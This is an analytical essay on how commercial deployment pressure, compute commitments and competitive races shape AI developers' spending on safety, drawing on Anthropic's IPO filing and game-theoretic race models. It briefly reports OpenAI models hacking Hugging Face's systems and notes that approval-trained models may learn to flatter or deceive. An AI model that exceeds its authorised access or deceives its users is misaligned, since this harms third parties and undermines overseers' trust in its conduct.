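# How deployment incentives and safety investment affect each other in AI development

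## Deployment, safety investment and feedback: the basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They earn money by deploying their models, or putting them into use, and they spend some of their staff, computing power and time on reducing the harm the models may cause. Deployment and safety work affect each other. Revenue from deployment pays for safety research, but the prospect of more revenue also encourages developers to cut safety tests short. An accident can drive customers away, while a long test can let a rival get ahead. Over several years these influences might cancel out, or they might reinforce each other, so that commercial pressure and safety work shift together in one direction.

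### What a developer divides

Computing power, or compute, is usually the scarcest resource a developer has to allocate. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for the compute to train and run its models. Managers can assign compute, like engineers, to new capabilities, customers or safety. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), divides developers' compute into research and development, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Safety work uses both, since alignment experiments need research compute and filters that screen every customer's request need inference compute. Time is harder to manage because a company cannot buy more of it before a rival's launch.

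A developer's deployment incentive is whatever it gains by putting a model into use sooner or more widely, including revenue, market share, data and faster research. If deploying before rivals brings a lasting gain in profit or market share, economists call this a first-mover advantage.

Part of the incentive to deploy a model does not depend on customers. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. According to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Before anyone outside the company has seen a model, using it internally can speed up work on its successor and expose the company to the model's faults.

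A developer is racing when it works at full speed, and pacing when it limits capability to what current safety measures can handle. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry for something close to pacing, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Kinds of safety investment

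Safety investment is the staff, compute, money and calendar time that a developer spends on reducing the harm its models may cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, reviews the technical methods and their drawbacks. Some safety work makes the product better as well as safer, and some makes it slower or more expensive.

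| Kind of work | What the developer pays for | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Methods that make a model act as people intend | Often an improvement: the model follows instructions better |
| Evaluations before release | Tests for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour | Mixed: testers find faults before customers do, but the release waits |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests; filters on inputs and outputs | Mixed: fewer accidents, but filters use extra compute |
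| Security | Protection of models and data against theft | Little that users notice, though it protects their data and the firm's trade secrets |
| Monitoring | Checks on users and on AI agents for misuse or misbehaviour | Mixed: staff catch abuse, but enforcement can hinder legitimate research |

Safety work is most vulnerable when it does little to improve the product. A company that cares only about sales will still pay for a model that follows instructions. It has much less reason to pay for a test whose best possible result is that nothing happens, or for tools that verify a model's inner workings. Bengio and colleagues note that these tools rarely perform as well as other methods in practice.

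Even profitable safety work can go wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, teaches helpful behaviour effectively. But a model trained too hard to win approval may learn to flatter or deceive. Commercial demand can therefore fund a lot of "alignment" work without funding the parts that matter most in a dangerous system.

### Amount and share

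Suppose a developer's budget grows from 100 to 300 and its safety spending from 10 to 20. That spending has doubled, but the safety share, which is safety investment as a fraction of the total of the same resource, has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. A company spokesman and a critic could each quote a correct figure and leave opposite impressions. Only 10 of the 200 added units, or 5%, went to safety. The developer would have had to spend 30 on safety to keep the share at 10%.

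Whether the amount of safety investment or its share of the total is the better guide depends on how the need for safety work grows. The amount is the better guide for a fixed set of tests, which costs about the same whatever else the company does. If every new model and every additional agent needs its own testing and oversight, a falling share is a warning, but it does not prove that safety work is inadequate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that a widening gap between capability and control does not establish that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

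A developer's safety share also depends on how it is defined. When Anthropic published the safety share of its research compute, it took the cautious approach of counting work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, Soni reports. A developer with 100 units of research compute might use 10 for pure safety work and 15 for work that serves both ends equally. Its safety share would be 10% under Anthropic's rule and 25% under a rule that counts the shared work as safety. If research uses only half of the company's compute, the 10% becomes 5% of the total. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026). A company's safety share of compute may therefore be well below its safety share of staff. Two developers' percentages are comparable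 only if they measure the same resource by the same rule.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

The vocabulary of feedback comes from system dynamics, the study of how loops of cause and effect shape behaviour over time. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines feedback as a causal effect that comes back to influence its original cause. Each link between two quantities in a loop has a plus sign if the second moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign if it moves in the opposite direction. A loop is reinforcing if the product of its signs is positive, so that a change returns to its starting point and grows, and balancing if the product is negative, so that the change returns and shrinks.

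AI research done with AI is a clear example of a reinforcing loop, because better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to Chan and Huamani, METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

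Joint drift is a gradual change in deployment incentives and safety investment in which each change in one helps cause the next change in the other. It needs a reinforcing loop that runs through both. For example, if developer A tests for longer, its rival B has less to fear from waiting, so B's deployment incentive weakens. B can then test for longer too, which weakens A's deployment incentive and lets A test for longer still. Each of these four links is negative, meaning that the two quantities it connects move in opposite directions. The loop is reinforcing because four negatives multiply to a positive.

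The feedback loop can lower or raise safety investment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how it lowers investment: one company reduces safety testing to deploy faster, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions barely change. This outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing only its own choice. The loop can raise investment if A announces an extra month of tests and B's managers, seeing less danger in delay, add testing time of their own, which makes A's decision easier to keep.

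Whether a reinforcing loop levels off depends on how strongly each company responds to the other. Suppose A cuts its testing by 10 days, and each company then responds to the other's latest cut with one 60% as large. B cuts 6 days, A another 3.6, B another 2.2, and so on. The cuts add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 days across the two companies, and testing settles at a lower level. If each response were at least as large as the cut before it, the cuts would continue until there was no testing left.

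Balancing loops in AI development tend to start with an incident or a poor safety result. Ghaffary reports for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. In September, OpenAI held back the release of a new model because of a poor result in safety evaluations alone, according to the Los Angeles Times. The loop closes if the pause also makes another incident or poor result less likely.

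Developers have tried to build such loops in advance through safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues write that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and that several developers tightened their safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. They add that outsiders have done little to check compliance. Such checks are part of external oversight, in which regulators, public institutes, auditors and independent evaluators check and constrain developers. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) treats periodic audits and regulatory feedback as balancing loops.

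Both kinds of loop can operate at once, and Ford calls the one strong enough to determine the overall direction the dominant loop. Delay matters a lot because revenue from an early release can arrive within weeks, while the harm that would make a company more cautious may take years to occur. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of ten years without disaster is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. A reckless company would probably see a decade of good results, and a balancing loop triggered only by disaster would not have changed its behavior in that time.

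### What would count as evidence of feedback

Deployment incentives and safety investment could rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Fast capability growth is the likeliest common cause. A more capable model is worth more to customers, which strengthens the deployment incentive, and it is also more dangerous, which calls for more testing. Let D be the deployment incentive, S the safety investment and K the capability of models, and let Δ mean the change over one period. A simple version of the problem is then:

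ΔS(next period) = a·ΔD + c·ΔK

ΔD(next period) = b·ΔS + d·ΔK

D and S form a feedback loop only if a and b are both nonzero. The loop is reinforcing if a and b have the same sign and balancing if they have opposite signs. Even if both were zero, S and D would still move together because both depend on K. A convincing case for feedback therefore has to show influence in both directions, with each cause coming before its effect, and rule out capability growth and other common causes. A finding that developers shorten tests after a rival's launch would show influence in only one direction. The case would also need evidence that shorter tests later raised the pressure to deploy.

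Laboratory experiments can show which event came first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's previous move and their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If two such players faced each other, each player's choice would affect the other's next choice, creating a feedback loop. The game was stylised, with no boards, customers or regulators, so the result makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is in real companies.

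The METR study gives a fair idea of how much researchers can learn from company data. Its researchers confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration. They also warned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. An equivalent study of safety spending would need a long series of figures. Anthropic's published share covers only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae, so it cannot show a trend or its cause. The company intends to publish its measures regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its staff would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace, which concedes that a developer's internal figures depend on what its rivals do.

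Even a long series of data might mislead. Paz (2025) points out in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that feedback effects are often delayed and indirect, and recommends explicit causal models to separate correlation from causes that a policy could change.

### Harm to third parties

A developer could invest too little in safety even without any feedback loop. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because many potential harms from AI fall on people who neither made nor bought the product, and because companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is a system that lets someone create non-consensual intimate imagery. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not pay for, so the cost of making the product is lower than its cost to society.

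In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm, $6 million of it to the developer and $24 million to others. Society as a whole would gain $20 million from the safeguard, but the developer would lose $4 million, so a profit-seeking developer leaves it out. If courts made the developer pay for half of the harm to others, its share of the harm would rise to $18 million and it would buy the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI, partly because victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice and several companies share responsibility for the finished system.

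Experts see the same mismatch across AI risks generally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned the main responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies such as regulators. The study describes this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which those who control a risk do not bear its consequences.

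Developers bear some of the cost of unsafe deployment. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify deployed models "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives every developer a stake in safety, but it also weakens a careful company's reason to spend on it, because that spending protects its rivals too and their carelessness can still harm it.

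*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows that counting all the harm does not always justify more safety investment. Its counterexample involves harm to consumers that the firms' fines do not cover. In the model, total harm is the number of units sold times the harm per unit. Safety investment lowers the harm per unit, but a firm that invests more in safety also sells more. If harm per unit falls from 10 to 8 while sales rise from 100 to 130, total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,040. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs.

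## How revenue from one model creates pressure to release the next

A model that sells well helps its developer raise money and sign long contracts for computing power. The developer then has to keep revenue growing to pay for those contracts, and customers tend to spend more when models improve. The success of one model therefore makes a delay in releasing the next more expensive. Internal deployment is a second source of pressure, and it doesn't depend on customers.

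Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rare view of both. A US company must file a prospectus, on Form S-1, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed.

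### From revenue to capital

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and two customers reportedly accounted for about a fifth of the total (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*). Such revenue can fall as fast as it rises because the customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

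Investors value Anthropic on the revenue they expect later. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims on shares (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Its run-rate revenue, which projects the latest month's sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Buyers paid more than 18 times that revenue, a price that makes sense only if sales keep growing for years.

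It is less clear how much of the growth comes from new models. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. On his Substack, thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. He expected growth to recover with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. In October, the first full month after the release, the run-rate rose 14%, from about $71 billion to $81 billion. Three months at that pace would compound to about 48%, close to the third quarter's 47%, so October shows no clear acceleration.

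A shortage of computing power may explain part of this. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", with more demand than it can serve (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If it already can't meet demand for its current model, releasing a better one a month late may lose it little revenue. But Anthropic has ordered a great deal of new capacity, much of it for delivery from 2027, and will then need enough demand to use it. The pressure to release could therefore be stronger in two years than it was when the company went public. Falling prices add to this pressure. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, so customers must run about 67% more tasks to bring in the same revenue.

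### Contracts that outlast the models

Developers order compute long before they know what their models will earn. Anthropic links its second-quarter efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. In the third quarter, the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. Anthropic gave this as one of two main reasons why its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million in the third. The other was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Such a result gives managers good reason to commit to more capacity earlier, based on a forecast.

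Press estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. The October filing left the total blank, and the November amendment filled it in.

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted on thezvi | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable |
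| At least $518 billion | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus; about 80% noncancelable or payable regardless of use |
| About $750 billion | NDTV Profit | More than $600 billion of reported commitments, plus up to $150 billion in deals still under negotiation |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All deals named in the October filing, adding up minimums, maximums and estimates |
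| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amended filing, reported by Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including those signed after 30 September |

The last figure is the best one for what Anthropic has promised to pay, but it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

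The payment dates matter as much as the total. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and Business Today reports more than $450 billion due by 2030 and about as much again by 2045. If the 12 months began on 1 October 2026, payments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 would average roughly $117 billion a year. That is 44% more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October, and the company would have to pay salaries as well. Anthropic grew by 47% in one quarter, so it could close the gap quickly if it kept growing, but not if its growth stopped.

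Almost none of Anthropic's large contracts let it leave if demand is lower than expected. Tom's Hardware lists about $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, which Anthropic can end only on default. It also lists minimum payments of at least $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The agreement with Google has similar terms, and the amended filing raised its amount from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. These contracts last five to ten years, while Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 within months.

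### What a delay would cost

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity under their agreement has arrived in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That would be 55% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was $5.65 billion ($16.96 billion for the quarter). At October's run-rate of $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, it would be 46%.

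Anthropic is less constrained than the example suggests. SpaceXAI is the easiest of the large suppliers to leave, since Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. It then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Before expenses and any change in its cash since September, the total is about $249 billion, three and a half times the commitments due in the first 12 months.

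A simple calculation shows how the cost of a delay depends on growth. Let R be the current quarter's revenue and suppose revenue multiplies by g every quarter. If a late model pushes the whole growth path back by one quarter, the revenue lost over the next N quarters is:

Loss = R·(g^N − 1)

With R at $17.0 billion and growth of 10% a quarter, a one-quarter delay costs about $7.9 billion over the following year, or 3% of the $249 billion. If growth stayed at 47% a quarter, which is unlikely for a whole year, the same delay would cost $62 billion, or 25%. The formula overstates the loss if customers are waiting for compute anyway, and understates it if they move to a rival and stay there. In either case, the company growing fastest loses the most by waiting. This makes the loop reinforcing, because a successful release raises growth, and higher growth increases the revenue lost by testing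 the next model for longer.

Fixed commitments also make accidents more expensive. If a serious incident stopped sales for two quarters, Anthropic would lose about $34 billion at third-quarter levels and still owe its suppliers. At 10% growth, an extra quarter of testing would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an incident by at least 23 percentage points. Few tests are likely to be that effective, so a developer that counted only its own revenue, and not the harm to others, would usually release without the extra testing.

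Anthropic could survive delaying a release by a few months, and probably could do so several times. The contracts do not force it to release any particular model by a set date. They would start to limit its choices if caution kept its models behind its rivals' models for a year or more, because its bills would rise as its cash ran down.

### Investors, lenders and suppliers

Public shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic's release decisions. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. On paper, these arrangements are a strong defence against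 investors who want faster releases, although Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

Investors can still put pressure on the company through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next round of compute, and it reduces employees' wealth. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most other existing shares can be sold within 180 days, according to The Tech Portal. An engineer deciding in those months whether a test result justifies holding back a launch may have a large personal sum at stake. There is no evidence that this has swayed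 anyone at Anthropic, but it is an ordinary conflict of interest, and the voting structure does not address it.

Lenders and suppliers have firmer claims than shareholders because Anthropic owes them money under contract. The special share protects the founders from a hostile shareholder vote but not from creditors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

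Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of stock in the private sale, and that AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC also took part. Some of this money will return to them as payment for chips and data centres. A supplier with a stake in its customer has some reason to renegotiate rather than push it into default, which might ease the pressure. But Anthropic also warns that some of the suppliers rely on outside financing themselves. If that financing runs out, capacity may arrive late or cost more. A slowdown at one large developer could affect lenders who have never dealt with it.

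On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and pledged to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that the offering had strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances. The cash figures support this argument for the next year or two. The prospectus is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does so. If that reading is right, the pledge means little, because it depends on Anthropic's competitors.

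### The channel that needs no customers

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying users. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource, so safety experiments have to compete with other uses for the same machines. It does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

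These figures give a rough idea of how much Anthropic values its next model. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue on average. An extra dollar would probably have brought in less, and some of the machines may suit training better than serving. Still, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve and chose to keep two-thirds of its compute away from customers, so it must expect future models to earn back a great deal of forgone revenue.

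According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus centers on "closing the loop", and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future in which AI agents can build and train models themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

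An eightfold increase in code amounts to much less than an eightfold increase in research. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects doubts from several observers about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better successors. One of them, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of a startup that works on automating jobs, pointed to bottlenecks in data and compute. Better code cannot make a training run finish sooner if the chips are unavailable. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks is a better guide to the strength of this channel than the volume of code.

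Faster research also strengthens the incentive to cut safety tests. Suppose a new model takes nine months of engineering and three months of safety tests. If AI agents make the engineering three times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to six, and the tests fill half of it instead of a quarter. Cutting one month of tests then shortens the cycle by a sixth instead of a twelfth, so the reward for cutting tests doubles even if developers are as careful as before. AI could reduce this pressure if it sped up the tests as well. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

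A developer that postpones a public release for safety reasons loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one. Launch dates are therefore a poor measure of restraint. A better measure would be whether a failed safety test also limits what staff and agents may do with the model internally.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines what counts as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" that definition. According to Rijo, meeting it would trigger extra safety rules, which might slow the research or strengthen the safeguards around it. However, Anthropic wrote the definition and can change it.

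### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI appeared to have committed even more relative to its revenue. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's cloud investment commitment at $1.4 trillion, against annualised revenue of about $20 billion. That is 70 years of revenue at the rate of the time, compared with 11 years for Anthropic's $895.4 billion at its October 2026 rate. The comparison is crude because the dates differ and the OpenAI total may include plans as well as binding contracts. OpenAI also forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. A company with such a forecast needs its investors to stay confident for years before its revenue can cover its costs.

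OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that the company does not plan to list before 2027. Weak markets for AI stocks may have made the decision easier. If Altman's account is right, safety concerns influenced a decision about raising capital, the reverse of what the revenue loop would predict.

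Google, by contrast, can pay for its Gemini models out of search advertising and its other businesses, so a late model would not leave it unable to pay for its data centres. It also earns money when a rival does well. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Google sells Anthropic computing power, resells Claude and competes with it. If long contracts and nervous investors fully explained fast releases, Google would be the developer most able to wait.

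After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT, Asianet Newsable reports. To make room for this, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents.

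## How competition lowers the share of resources spent on safety

OpenAI's "code red" took staff away from commercial projects, but a developer under pressure from a rival can also free up people, compute and time by cutting safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the usual reason, that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Economists and game theorists have modeled this pressure, and in some of their models competition makes companies wait too long instead. Most of the results depend on the assumptions that the winner of the race gets much more than anyone else and that a developer can become safer only by becoming slower.

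### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

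A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has made its AI more dangerous for nothing. The expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives the equilibrium safety level:

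s = µ/(e·n), or 1 if µ is at least e·n

With µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team in a crowded field will probably lose, so its own caution will probably make no difference, but a small cut in safety gives it the same advantage as it would with fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this equilibrium through a series of small cuts, with each team responding to the others. This is the same reinforcing loop as in the earlier example of two companies cutting their testing time.

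In the formula, a team gains little by skimping on safety if µ is large, because differences in skill then decide the race. If e is zero, no team has a reason to skimp.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster from the model's formulas with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
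|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team, so the danger is greatest when the top two teams are evenly matched.

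Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Real developers probably come closest to the case of full information, since they can test each other's products once these are on sale. They know less about the models their rivals use only internally. Keeping everyone ignorant is hardly practical, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement. Their other suggestions are to merge teams, share technology, agree on common aims and favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

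The model leaves out customers, budgets and second chances. Each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit, so the conflict between safety and speed is an assumption of the model.

### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety, which brings the model closer to how a real company sets the share it spends on safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

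If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. Suppose two firms have 60 units each and spend half on safety and half on speed, for an industry total of 60 units on each. If four firms have 30 units each instead, and competition lowers each firm's safety share to 30%, the industry spends 36 units on safety and 84 on speed. Each firm's safety budget is then 9 units, down from 30. If the firms keep their safety findings to themselves, the first AGI will have less than a third as much safety work behind it as in the two-firm case.

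Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. In larger markets, firms expect to lose from it but race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that they do so because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

This can be put into numbers. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and that AGI brings catastrophe with a probability of 20%. If n equally strong firms race, each expects:

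(0.8 × 100)/n − 0.2 × 100 = 80/n − 20

With two firms in the race, each expects to gain 20. With four, each breaks even, and with five, each expects to lose 4. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that leaves while the others continue expects to lose 20, so it stays in. The critical number of four depends entirely on the example's invented prize, loss and probability, so a regulator can't use it to judge how many real developers are too many. In the full model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, as each spends a smaller share of its resources on safety.

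The size of the catastrophe does not affect the firm's choice in this example, because the firm suffers it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion using real-options theory, which values investments that can be postponed. Its "suicide region" is the range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss, and this range widens as catastrophic risk rises. Both results require the winner to get almost all of the prize. The reasoning that a rival firm or country will go ahead anyway also fails if one participant's withdrawal would noticeably lower the risk for everyone, since staying in the race would then increase that participant's own risk.

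Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed. In that case, limiting everyone's compute could do harm. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

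A firm can also help by committing to a slower, safer path, if its rivals believe the commitment. In the model, the rivals then slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Amodei's call for industry-wide pacing would make sense for that reason alone, though he may have other motives.

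### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

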